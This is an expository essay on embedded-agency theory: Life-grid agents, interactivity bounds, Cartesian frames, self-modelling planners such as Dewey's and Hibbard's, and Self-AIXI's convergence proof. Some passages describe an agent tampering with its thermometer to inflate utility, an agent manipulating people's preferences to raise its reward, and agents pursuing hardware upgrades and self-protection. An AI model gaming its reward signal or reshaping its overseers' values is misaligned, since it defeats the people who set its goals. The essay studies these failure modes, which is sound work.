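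Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells. Each cell has three live neighbours and survives, and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block lasts forever if nothing disturbs it. But a single stray live cell can destroy it. If one appears in line with the block's top row, with one dead cell in between, two dead cells beside the block have three live neighbours each. They come alive and turn the block into a two-by-three rectangle. The rectangle's two middle cells have five live neighbours each, so they die at the next step.

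Such trouble can come from far away, because small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. Suppose the surroundings are empty with probability 0.5 and otherwise contain one glider, which is equally likely to come from any of the four diagonal directions and wrecks the heart after 20 steps. If only the first 100 steps count, an unprotected heart survives for an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 steps. A seven-cell pattern called the eater can absorb a glider and then restore itself. One eater in the right place protects the heart from one direction and raises the average to 70 steps, and four eaters raise it to 100. With l = 4, the square has room only for the heart, so the best program depends on l as well as on the surroundings.

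If gliders could arrive at any time and along any path, fixed defences would not be enough. Orseau and Ring suggest that the best pattern might have to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways. The pattern still would not have to represent the goal of survival, because the utility function is part of the definition of V and need not also appear in the agent.

After a few steps, it may be hard to tell which cells are the agent. The heart may drift out of its original square, and the boundary between agent and environment can blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring accept this and treat every later πₜ as a window onto whatever part of the grid the utility function needs, which could be the whole grid.

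### Does the definition assume too little?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes "so few assumptions".

The heart example gives them some support. In an empty world, a bare block of four cells gets the highest possible score, so by this definition it is an optimal agent. One would expect a theory of intelligence to distinguish agents from durable objects. AIXI's formula describes how an agent learns and plans, and theorists can use it to prove how quickly the agent's predictions improve. They can't derive anything comparable from the space-time formula until someone specifies ρ, which stands for the universe we live in, and Orseau and Ring admit that we "greatly lack insight" into ρ. Orseau and Ring also concede that their formula makes it harder to reason about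 an agent's actions, because it hides the exchange between agent and environment.

Still, Orseau and Ring offered the formula as a statement of what the builders of general AI are trying to achieve, and for that purpose it helps to assume little. The assumption they dropped, that nothing in the world can affect the policy, is false of every real machine. Their framework can also pose questions that a dualistic theory cannot, such as which environments were most likely to have produced a given agent. The definition is therefore a reasonable standard for judging agents from outside, but to learn how an embedded agent should reason, a theorist has to add assumptions about the world or the agent's goals.

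### A small automaton in a large world

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) adds both. It studies continual learning, in which an agent never settles on a final solution because the world is too big for it to learn completely. Researchers usually create this condition by restricting the agent's memory or computing power. The paper instead derives the restriction from the fact that the agent is inside the world.

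Their environment is universal, which means it can run any algorithm, including any agent's program. It is also local, which means every cell follows the same rule and its next value depends only on a finite set of cells around it. The Game of Life has both properties.

Because of locality, every region has a boundary. In Life, the states of a ten-by-ten square of cells and the 44 cells around it are enough to predict the square one step ahead. For five steps, the number of surrounding cells needed rises to 20² − 10² = 300.

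The agent is an automaton that occupies some of the cells. It has input cells, output cells and internal cells, and at each step it uses its input and internal state to compute an output and a new internal state. One step of the automaton may take several steps of the world. If the input cells make up the whole boundary of the internal cells over those steps, the outside can affect the inside only through the inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an automaton is in the same position as an agent in a POMDP, so the usual separation of agent and environment also exists within a single world. A glider that disrupts the internal cells still counts as an input, though the automaton may never recover from the internal state that follows.

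With ten binary internal cells, the automaton has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states. If its input stays constant, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on, so it can't produce a sequence with a period longer than 1,024 steps. A bigger automaton has a higher limit, but it is always smaller than the world around it. The automaton also can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't read or write the finest details of its world. The world may also go through several steps for each step of the automaton.

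### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues give this agent an aim, which they call interactivity. An agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs. Its interactivity over the next T steps is

I = K(future) − K(future | past).

K is Kolmogorov complexity, as in the simplicity prior, and "future" is the agent's next T steps of behaviour. In K(future | past), the program also receives the agent's past behaviour as input. An agent that only outputs zeros has an interactivity of about 0, because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that outputs coin tosses also has an interactivity of about 0, because its past doesn't help predict them. If an agent's future takes 600 bits to describe from scratch but only 50 bits given its past, its interactivity is 550.

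Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting, though they describe this as speculative. A machine that plays a random 1,000-bit recording in a loop has an interactivity of nearly 1,000, although it learns nothing from experience. A high score therefore shows that the agent's past and future have a lot of information in common, but not necessarily that the agent adapts.

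Their main theorem connects interactivity with capacity. If C is the agent's capacity in bits, the highest interactivity that it can reach satisfies

αC − c < max I ≤ C + c,

where α is a fraction below 1 and c stands for constants that do not depend on the agent. With C = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the maximum is somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 bits. For the upper bound, they note that I cannot exceed K(future), and that a description of the automaton is enough to generate its behaviour. For the lower bound, they construct an automaton that stores part of its history and uses a fraction α of its capacity to simulate a smaller automaton. It tries out every possible future of length T and picks the output that leads to the highest interactivity.

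The upper bound assumes that the automaton generates its own behaviour, but the definition of behaviour also includes inputs. For example, if a ten-bit automaton faces a lamp that repeatedly flashes the same random 1,000-bit pattern, its past inputs predict its future ones, so its interactivity seems to be close to 1,000, far above its capacity. The argument is safer for an agent that receives only its own outputs as input, the kind that Lewandowski and colleagues tested.

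No computer can calculate K in general, so they replaced it with prediction error. Two copies of a predictor forecast the agent's behaviour over the next few steps. One copy stays frozen while the other keeps learning, and the agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the frozen copy's squared errors are 4, 4 and 4 and the learning copy's are 4, 1 and 0.25, the score is 12 − 5.25 = 6.75. The agent scores highest when its actions are hard to predict now but easy to learn. It also has to keep learning. If the predictor stops learning, both copies make the same errors and the score immediately drops to zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict it accurately.

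In the experiment, the agent had no environment and saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. The linear predictor forecast a discounted sum of the agent's future actions, so it was a self-model in the sense that it predicted the agent's own behaviour. The policy was a neural network with up to four layers. At each step, the program simulated ten actions ahead, adjusted the policy to raise the score, took one action and updated the predictor.

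Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear type that turns negative signals into zero, could not keep their scores up, and their actions had no predictable structure. Purely linear networks did keep their scores up. Their actions formed a slowly changing wave, which a fixed linear predictor could follow for a short time and a learning one could follow indefinitely. Extra width raised the linear networks' scores slightly, and extra depth raised them a lot.

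Training through ten simulated steps of a four-layer network is like training a network of 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed. The experiment is also only loosely related to the theorem. A stack of linear layers can represent only what a single layer can, so the deeper linear networks probably did better because they could change faster. The experiment shows that extra parameters can help an agent stay ahead of its own predictor, but it doesn't test the bound on interactivity.

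### Where the agent ends

Somebody still has to decide which cells are the automaton. Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, treats any division between agent and environment as one way of describing a world that may allow many others. A Cartesian frame is a matrix. Each row is a way the agent can choose to be, each column is a way the environment can be, and each entry is the possible world that results. In the slides for Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020), an agent that can see the weather decides whether to carry an umbrella, unless a meteor has struck before it was born:

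| | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
| Never carry | none, rain | none, sun | meteor |
| Carry only in rain | umbrella, rain | none, sun | meteor |
| Carry only in sun | none, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

An agent controls a fact if one row guarantees it and another row rules it out. It observes a fact if, for any two rows, it also has a row that copies the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. Without the meteor column, this agent controls whether it has an umbrella and observes whether it is raining. With the column, it controls nothing. Every row then has the meteor world, where the agent is absent, as one of its entries, so no row can guarantee a fact that is false in that world or rule out one that is true there.

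Garrabrant proves that no fact is both observable and controllable, as long as the environment has at least one column. If an agent could observe a fact it controlled, it could adopt the policy of making the fact false whenever it was true. So within a frame, an agent cannot treat its own free choice as something it already knows and can respond to.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines operations that move the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, its gripper can be open or closed, and the weather can be rainy or sunny. If the gripper's controller belongs to the agent, the frame has four rows and two columns. If the controller belongs to the environment, the frame has two rows and four columns. The eight entries are the same in both frames, but the agent controls the gripper only in the first. Garrabrant and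 colleagues call the second frame's agent a subagent of the first frame's agent.

Another operation describes the same agent at two times. A driver can take a seaside road (worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun), a highway (always 5) or a country road (always 6). She can guarantee 6 by taking the country road, but if she commits to avoiding it, she becomes a smaller agent who can guarantee only 5.

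The automaton in *The World Is Bigger!* has a more physical boundary, since it consists of particular cells. Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022) explains how such boundaries relate to frames. If a world has ten binary cells, assigning three to the agent and seven to the environment also splits the world's 1,024 states into 8 agent states times 128 environment states, so every physical boundary yields a frame. But a frame does not require a physical boundary, because one can ask what would be different if an algorithm or a gene were different, even though neither has a fixed set of atoms.

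A frame takes the agent's freedom to choose for granted, and nothing in the mathematics determines whether a given row-and-column description picks out something that deserves to be called an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this question has no answer until someone chooses a frame, by which they mean more than a boundary. They start from four conditions of agency that biologists and philosophers have proposed, and argue that each depends on a prior choice:

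- **A boundary.** A stick may or may not be part of the person who uses it to feel the way. For a learning program, one can include the whole neural network in the agent or only its last few layers, and its optimal policy can change as a result.
- **Being the source of one's actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not seem to act. Tests for this use a causal model, and the verdict can depend on which variables the model contains.
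- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy responds to its inputs, so one observer can call it adaptive. Another can point out that it always gives the same response to the same input.

Garrabrant's theory formalizes the first choice but does not cover goals or adaptation. Abel and colleagues discuss all four choices, but they do not formally define a frame or offer a proof. In Garrabrant's theory, moving the boundary changes which agent is being described and what it controls, and the mathematics relates the two descriptions, whereas for Abel and colleagues, a change of frame can turn an agent into a mere object.

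They call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Whether a system is an agent can depend on the frame even if some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues mention one way to rank frames, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as an agent when doing so helps explain or predict what it does. By that test the bare heart in the Game of Life is an object, since we can predict everything it does by knowing that it stays put until something hits it. A pattern that kept moving its heart out of the way of gliders from any direction would be much easier to predict if we treated it as trying to survive.

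## Learning the results of one's own future behaviour

Orseau and Ring's formula covers everything an agent will do, because ρ determines each of the agent's later states. An agent that doesn't know ρ has to learn from experience how it will behave. AIXI never learns this, since it assumes it will always be free to pick the best action. Two proposals drop that assumption.

### Forced inaction

The simpler proposal comes from *World-models containing self-models*, a post by Daniel Dewey about planners in reinforcement learning. These planners learn an action model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. The planner builds a tree of possible action sequences, predicts the results of each, and begins the sequence with the highest total reward. Dewey imagines a task in which one action gives a high reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of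 the episode.

Suppose an episode lasts five steps and working pays 1 per step. Once per episode the agent can instead grab a prize from a shelf, which pays 3, but from then on it can only stand idle, which pays 0. The planner has received 1 every time it worked, so it predicts that working will also pay 1 when the shelf is empty. It therefore expects 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 from any plan that includes a grab. The real total depends on when the grab comes:

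| Step of the grab | Planner's forecast | Real total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 5 |

The planner has no reason to wait, and if later rewards count for less, it chooses to grab at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, it estimates that grabbing first is worth about 6.10 and grabbing last about 5.41. The second estimate is correct, but grabbing first is really worth 3.

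More episodes don't correct the mistake. After each grab, the planner observes the agent idling for four steps, and it predicts the results of idling correctly. The agent never works beside an empty shelf, so no observation contradicts the planner's prediction of the reward for doing so. The action model is accurate for every action the agent performs. The error is in the tree search, which still treats work as an available option.

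The error also depends on what the agent records in its history. If it recorded "work" whenever it chose to work, even when its body stood still, the action model would soon learn that working beside an empty shelf earns nothing. The robot with electrodes in its computer had the same problem when it relied on its record of movements.

### A model of what the agent actually does

Dewey's remedy is to learn an additional model that predicts the next state from the present state alone. Call it the behaviour model, since the agent's own habits help determine which state comes next. To evaluate an action, the system uses the action model for one step and the behaviour model for every step after that. If A is the action model and π is the policy the agent has been following, the behaviour model B learns

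B(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · A(s′ | s, a).

It only has to count how often one state follows another, without calculating this sum. The agent has always stood idle beside an empty shelf, so B predicts four idle steps after an early grab, which lowers the value of grabbing first from 7 to 3.

The value of working first now depends on what the agent has tended to do later. Suppose that during training it grabbed with probability 0.2 at each step for as long as the prize was there. Let W(n) be the average reward this behaviour earns over the last n steps of an episode if the prize is still on the shelf. Then

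W(n) = 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (1 + W(n − 1)), with W(0) = 0,

which gives 1.4, 2.52, 3.42 and 4.13 for one to four steps. At step 1, working is worth 1 + 4.13 = 5.13 and grabbing is worth 3, so the agent works. It also works at step 2 (4.42 against 3) and step 3 (3.52 against 3). At step 4, working is worth only 1 + 1.4 = 2.4, so the agent grabs, and it ends the episode with 6.

That is double what the original planner earned by grabbing at once, but one short of the maximum. If the agent reached step 5 with the prize still on the shelf, it would take the prize. But the behaviour model predicts that the agent would probably work instead, because it usually did so at that step in training. The agent now always grabs at step 4, so it never sees what it would do at step 5. It can only find out by occasionally working at step 4 as an experiment. Once more than half of its recorded visits to step 5 have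 ended in a grab, the agent expects more from waiting, so it waits and earns 7.

Dewey remarks that once the system models itself well enough, the method is effectively a tree search. He had found no problem with the approach but had no formal guarantee for it. The shelf example suggests that a guarantee would have to assume that the agent keeps exploring and that the state shows whether the agent is still free to act. If the agent could see only the step number, the behaviour model would predict the same mix of working and idling whether or not the agent had just grabbed the prize.

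### Does the world model contain the agent?

In a comment on the post, Jessica Taylor objected that this method "marginalizes over the agent". Marginalizing over a variable means summing it out, as the formula for B does with the action. Taylor granted that this is not a bad way to predict a particular quantity, but she wanted an integrated world model that can be used to reason about the agent whenever that helps a prediction. If some property of the agent's source code affects what will happen, a behaviour model can't reveal it until the agent has run that part of the code.

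For example, the agent's program might contain a line that shuts the agent down for maintenance at the start of episode 1,000. After 999 ordinary episodes, the behaviour model predicts another ordinary one, even though anyone who read the program would predict the shutdown.

Dewey was not sure that Taylor had described his proposal accurately. He wanted the agent to learn a model of the world that contained an approximate or precise model of the agent. He agreed that such a model would take a lot of computation to evaluate and might refer to itself, so the agent would need to handle logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about the results of computations it has not run. Taylor replied that neither model in his example involved reasoning about source code. She also raised the time-limit problem that Soares describes for a limited version of Solomonoff's predictor. They eventually agreed that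 the underlying difficulty is the general problem of reasoning about computations too large to carry out. Another commenter expected practical algorithms to look much like Dewey's, with an agent that gives itself almost no special treatment.

Taylor's objection is correct for the behaviour model as the post describes it. That model is a self-model only in that it forecasts behaviour, and even then it predicts the results of the agent's actions without identifying the actions. But this is enough to predict forced inaction, which is a regularity that an outsider could learn by watching the agent. The objection matters for events with no precedent in the agent's history, such as the maintenance shutdown. Dewey's wider proposal would cover those as well if the agent could find and run a good enough model of its own program, but neither he nor Taylor explained how it could.

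### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison came to the problem by thinking about upgrades to agents. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), he remarked that an agent's model of the environment should include the agent's own implementation, so that the agent could evaluate changes to it. He proposed a design for such an agent in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014).

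An agent with limited computing power can only approximate the best action. A faster computer would improve the approximation, so the agent has a reason to want one. But it can't discover how much it would gain by simulating its improved self, because its present computer is too slow to do the improved computer's calculations, and the world won't wait while it tries. Hibbard's agent therefore doesn't plan ahead. It looks back at how well things went after each of its past actions and learns to predict that result for the next one:

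1. After t steps, the agent gives each past step i a realised value, based on the utilities that it has received since then:

   ov(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γu(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γ^(t−i) u(hₜ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

2. It adds these values to its history as if they were observations, so that the observation oᵢ becomes the pair (oᵢ, ov(i)). Call the expanded history h′.
3. It looks for the program q that best explains h′, which is the one with the highest P(h′ | q) · 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits.
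4. For each possible next action a, it uses q to predict the realised value r of that action and takes the average:

   v(ha) = Σᵣ P(r | h′, a) · r.

5. It takes the action with the highest v.

Suppose the utilities so far are 0, 1 and 1, and γ = 0.5. The realised value of the first step is (0 + 0.5 + 0.25) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.75 / 0.875, or about 0.86. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) explains that the division scales a finite sum up to the size of an infinite one. A utility of 1 at every step forever would add up to 2, so 0.86 is a little under half the maximum. The second and third steps both have a realised value of 2, because every utility from the second step onward is 1.

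Unlike AIXI, which averages over all its hypotheses, this agent relies on a single program. In one of Hibbard's examples, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If the program is 10 bits long, its score is 0.128 / 2¹⁰, or 0.000125. A 14-bit program that prints exactly 1, 0, 1 scores 1 / 2¹⁴, or about 0.00006, so the agent prefers the random program. The agent is computable in principle because every program it considers has fixed memory and is certain to stop. But the search becomes exponentially harder as the history grows, so a real agent would have to approximate it too.

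The design makes no assumption about what the agent will be like after its next action. The agent may be faster, damaged or unable to move, and any effect on its success will show in the realised values. In the example of the prize on the shelf, suppose utilities are a third of the pay and γ = 0.9. At the end of a five-step episode, the realised value of grabbing at step 1 is 1 / 0.41 = 2.44. If the agent instead works at step 1 and saves the grab for step 5, the realised value of its first action is 1.80 / 0.41 = 4.40. An agent that has tried both can learn to wait without predicting that grabbing would leave it idle.

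Hibbard compares this agent to DeepMind's 2013 program that learned to play Atari games by predicting future scores. However, the Atari program updated its estimates on the assumption that its next action would be the one it currently rated highest, whereas Hibbard's agent uses the results of what it actually did next.

### Pricing a faster computer

*Self modeling and motivated value selection* (Hibbard, 2015) quotes and endorses a message in which Benja Fallenstein describes the idea more plainly. If an agent's average score has risen significantly every time it upgraded its hardware, a model much too small to simulate the world or the agent can still learn this pattern and predict that the next upgrade will raise the score too.

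For example, suppose a robot earns a utility of 0.4 per step and γ = 0.9, so that carrying on as before has a value of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Installing a new processor takes one step, during which the robot earns nothing. Engineers have tried five processors in it, each for a long period, and then put the old one back. Four of them raised its earnings to 0.6 and the other made no difference. An installation that works has a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and one that doesn't has a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. If q predicts success four times in five, the value of installing another processor is

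0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 3.6 = 5.04,

so the robot installs it. At no point does it work out what it would think with the new processor.

The agent can also extrapolate to untested computers. Hibbard cites D. R. Ferreira's finding that the Elo rating of a chess program, a measure of playing strength, depends in a roughly regular way on how many moves ahead it searches. Suppose each extra move of depth has added 70 points. Without playing any chess, the agent can estimate that two more moves would add 140 points and that, by the Elo formula, the program would then score about 69 per cent against opponents who are now its equals.

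The agent might also learn from what happens to others. Hibbard expects its preference for short programs to lead it to a single explanation for its own improvements and those it observes in other agents. This could partly make up for AIXI's failure to apply the lesson of other people's deaths to itself. However, fatal accidents never appear among the agent's own realised values, because the agent stops keeping a record after one.

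An agent that has never been upgraded has no experience from which to learn what upgrades do. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard proposes a training period in which the designers force upgrades, damage and acts of self-protection on the agent so that it can learn how each affects its value. The agent is free to choose only after this period. Forcing the upgrades also makes it easier to tell whether they help. If the agent bought processors only when things were already going well, high values would follow its purchases even if the processors were useless. If the designers choose the dates without regard to how the agent is doing, any consistent gain after an upgrade is probably due to the hardware.

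The book also applies the method to an agent whose opponent can predict it. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent with more computing power can learn to predict any fixed rule and beat it every time, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the games. Hibbard adds "choose at random" to the agent's actions and has the agent record only that it chose this action, not how the coin fell. The realised values of deliberately showing heads or tails then fall towards 0, while those of tossing stay at about half the maximum, so the agent learns to toss without needing a theory of its opponent.

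*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025), from the University of Alberta, tests a related idea. It gives an agent extra actions that change how much computing it does but have no direct effect on the outside world. The paper uses the rate of decisions to measure computing time, because every decision triggers the whole process of constructing a state, producing an action, storing the experience and learning. The agent learned from the consequences how to adjust its computing as it ran, whereas designers normally set the amount in advance. This supports the claim that an agent can learn how useful its own thinking is without simulating it. Buying hardware would be a harder test, because an agent can change its rate of decisions thousands of times but may have only a handful of upgrades to learn from.

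### Utilities that depend on the model

So far the utilities have been given, but Hibbard wants the agent to calculate them from its model of the world. Otherwise the agent may delude itself, a danger that Ring and Orseau analysed in 2011. For example, a robot whose utility depends on a thermometer reading can increase its utility by holding a match under the thermometer. If its utility depends instead on the room's temperature according to its model, the match doesn't help, provided the model is accurate enough to include the effect of matches on thermometers.

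This is circular, because the realised values depend on the utilities, the utilities depend on the model, and the agent fits the model to a history that includes the realised values. Hibbard avoids the circularity by calculating utilities with an earlier model. At step 10, for instance, the agent uses its model from step 9 to calculate the utilities and, from them, the realised values. It adds these values to the history before fitting the model for step 10. However, any mistake in the earlier model becomes a mistake about what the agent should want, and Hibbard acknowledges that such errors could lead the agent to act against its designers' intentions. In his later versions, the agent first observes, and starts to act only once its model is accurate enough.

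In those versions the utilities come from simulated people inside the model, who rate possible histories. The agent might then raise its utility by making real people easier to please. To prevent this, Hibbard has it judge each past action by the values people held just before it. Under the strictest form of the rule, the action gets a realised value of 0 if the agent calculates that people at any later step would rate the same events higher. Suppose people would have rated the results 0.4 before the action, but rate them 0.7 afterwards because the agent has persuaded them to want less. The agent records a 0 and learns to expect no value from that kind of persuasion. The same rule would penalise teaching people to enjoy music. Hibbard cautions that the rule's effect on future actions depends on how well the model generalises from past ones.

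### An out-of-date record

The most recent realised values are calculated from very few steps. In the example with utilities 0, 1 and 1, suppose the next utility is 0. The value of the first step falls only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.8, but that of the third step falls from 2 to 1.33. The problem is worst for actions that give high utility at once and do harm later. With γ = 0.9, grabbing the prize has the highest possible realised value immediately afterwards, 1 / 0.1 = 10. This falls to 5.26 after one idle step and reaches 2.44 only after four. The formula gives no value for an action the agent has not yet taken, so the agent has to extrapolate from its record, in which the newest entries are the least reliable. A designer could hold back each entry until enough steps have passed. But with γ = 0.99, it takes about 230 steps to cover 90 per cent of the total weight, and the agent would learn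 nothing from an action until then.

An agent that learns from past results also loses the guarantee that it will never choose to rewrite itself. Hibbard proves this guarantee for a dualistic agent that has enough computing power and changes itself only for a strict improvement. Any better policy would have to choose a better continuation at some later step, but the agent's rule already selects the best one at every step. The proof requires the agent to calculate its values exactly, apply its own rule to future steps and interact with the world only through actions and observations, and the self-modelling agent does none of these. Hibbard thinks that designers will have to estimate the probability that such an agent departs from its purpose, and make it as small as they can.

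Even the entries that have settled describe the agent as it used to be. A robot that opened a toolbox many times before it could use the tools has a long record of low values for opening toolboxes. If it then learns to use them, its prediction stays too low until it has opened the box often enough under its new policy, or until q includes the effect of skill on success. The agent that always grabbed at step 4 had the same problem. Hibbard's design does not separate the part of q that describes the world from the part that describes the agent's habits, so a change of policy can make the whole prediction outdated. An agent that models the two separately, such as Self-AIXI, can revise its forecast of its own actions and keep what it knows about toolboxes.

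## A separate model of one's own policy

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that uses one Bayesian mixture to model its environment and another to model its own policy. It is an alternative to AIXI, which plans exhaustively by working out the best action for every situation it might reach. Self-AIXI optimises only its next action and predicts its later actions from its own history.

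### Two mixtures

The mixture over environments is AIXI's ξ. The mixture over policies, ζ, has the same form:

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) · π(a | h).

Here ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π. After taking action a, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h) and leaves the weights of environments unchanged. After a percept, it reweights only the environments, in the same way.

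Suppose the agent keeps coming across buttons that give a reward when pressed, and ζ contains two policies. One always presses and has a weight of 0.1. The other tosses a coin to decide and has a weight of 0.9. The agent therefore predicts that it will press with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. It presses, because pressing gives a reward, and the weight of the first policy rises to 0.1 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18. After a second press, that weight is 0.31 and the predicted probability of pressing again is 0.65.

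To value an action, the agent combines the two mixtures:

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ) r + γ · Σₐ′ ζ(a′ | hae) · Q(hae, a′)].

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. Its formula for Q is the same as AIXI's, except that it takes an average over the next action a′, weighted by ζ, instead of the maximum. The calculation still never ends, and it is still uncomputable if the mixtures are wide enough. But an approximation can estimate the average by simulating typical futures, without searching for the best action at every step of each one.

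Catt and colleagues also write Q as an average over policy-environment pairs, using the policies' weights from before action a. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the weights should take a into account. Suppose half the weight is on policies that enter the workshop with probability 0.9 and use the tools there, and half is on policies that enter with probability 0.1 and never use the tools. Before acting, the agent gives itself a 0.5 chance of being a tool user. If it enters, that chance rises to 0.9, because the tool-using policies are nine times as likely to enter. The recursive formula above includes this correction.

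### Predicting one's own improvements

Self-AIXI picks the action with the highest Q, so by its own estimate its choice is always at least as good as the behaviour it had predicted. That choice becomes part of the history ζ learns from, so the next forecast is of a slightly better agent. If ζ contains every computable policy, it can also learn the general rule that this agent takes the highest-value action, and apply that rule to new situations.

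As the forecast improves, the agent can aim for more distant rewards. Suppose there is no discounting, and the agent can either take a certain reward of 0.6 or try for a reward of 1 that requires n further correct choices. If it expects to get each choice right with probability 0.8, the larger reward is worth trying for when n is at most 2, since 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. With a probability of 0.9 the limit is 4 choices, and with 0.99 it is 50. In all these cases, the agent searches at most one step ahead.

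Catt and colleagues wanted a theoretical explanation of why a similar method works in programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's system for learning board games and Atari games. In MuZero, a neural network suggests moves. A search then looks several moves ahead, starting from those suggestions, and usually finds better moves. The network learns to predict the moves the search chose, so the next search starts from better suggestions. Meulemans and colleagues describe the effect for an agent that plans k steps ahead. Once its self-model has learned to predict k-step plans, planning another k steps on top of it is like planning 2k steps, and so on. Self-AIXI is the extreme case with k = 1, and it uses an exact Bayesian mixture instead of a network.

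### The agent that stays put

A low forecast can also prevent the agent from correcting it. Suppose the agent is in a room that gives a reward of 0.6 at every step. It can go to a second room, but the door will lock behind it. The second room gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent presses a button there, and 0 if it doesn't. The agent knows all this, but it gives itself only a 0.5 chance of pressing. It therefore values going at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 it gets by staying, so it stays. AIXI assumes that it will press, so it values going at 1 and goes.

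Self-AIXI would press the button if it were in the second room, since 1 is more than 0, but it never learns this. If the policies that would press and the policies that wouldn't are equally likely to stay in the first room, staying doesn't change their relative weights, and the forecast remains at 0.5 forever. The agent at the lever machine was stuck in the same way, but it didn't know a fact about the machine, whereas Self-AIXI is ignorant only about itself.

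Experience with other buttons can help. If ζ treats a new button like the old ones, the agent that has already pressed two rewarding buttons gives itself a 0.65 chance of pressing a third, which is enough to make it go.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, has a similar example, which he credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent wants to reach another island and can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure that it would swim, it may never jump in.

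Even being nearly certain of its own policy is not enough for the agent. Suppose ζ gives a weight of 0.99 to the agent's true policy, which is to stay in the first room but to press the button if it is ever in the second, and 0.01 to a policy of wandering between rooms without pressing buttons. The true policy never goes to the second room, so going there would reduce its weight to 0 and leave only the wandering policy. The agent therefore expects that it wouldn't press the button if it went, and it stays. Wyeth tried to prove that a closely related agent is nearly optimal if it trusts itself enough, but he later marked the theorem as broken because such an agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

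### The convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, on a condition that excludes cases like the locked room. They call an agent that meets it "sensible off-policy". Let Δ(h) be the value that the agent would lose, from history h onwards, by behaving as it predicts and not optimally, with both values calculated using ξ. From some step on, it must be true that

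E[maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · Δ(hae)] ≤ (1 + α) · E[Δ(hae)], with 1 + α < 1/γ.

E is the average over the histories that the agent generates. On the left, the next action is whichever leads to the greatest loss, and on the right it is the one the agent takes. The agent's predicted behaviour may therefore be somewhat worse in situations it avoids than in those it enters, but if γ = 0.9 the loss can be at most about 11 per cent greater. (The paper states the condition for the agent's policy, but the proof applies it to the predicted behaviour.)

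In the two-room example, let γ = 0.9 and let the reward for the step spent moving be 0.6. The best plan then has a value of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96, so an agent that stays loses 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36. An agent that has gone to the second room and has a 0.5 chance of pressing loses 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This loss is 39 per cent larger, so the condition fails.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The true environment μ has positive weight in ξ.
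- Self-AIXI's own policy has positive weight in ζ.
- The agent is sensible off-policy.

It then follows that

E[V*(h) − V(h)] → 0 as the history grows,

where V* is the value of AIXI's policy and V is the value of Self-AIXI's, both calculated with ξ, and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI generates in μ. The proof has four steps:

1. Since Self-AIXI's policy is in the mixture, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies to ζ, and the agent learns to predict its own behaviour along the path it takes.
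2. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q. If it could gain much by changing one predicted action, its real behaviour would be clearly better than its forecast. By step 1 that difference disappears, so the most it can gain from a single change, β, shrinks to 0.
3. The loss at any moment is at most β plus γ times the loss after the next action. Because the agent is sensible off-policy, the loss can never exceed β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, this is about 0.018, and it shrinks along with β.
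4. So far the averages are over histories drawn from ξ. Since ξ gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, the expected loss in μ is at most 1/w(μ) times as large, and it also goes to 0.

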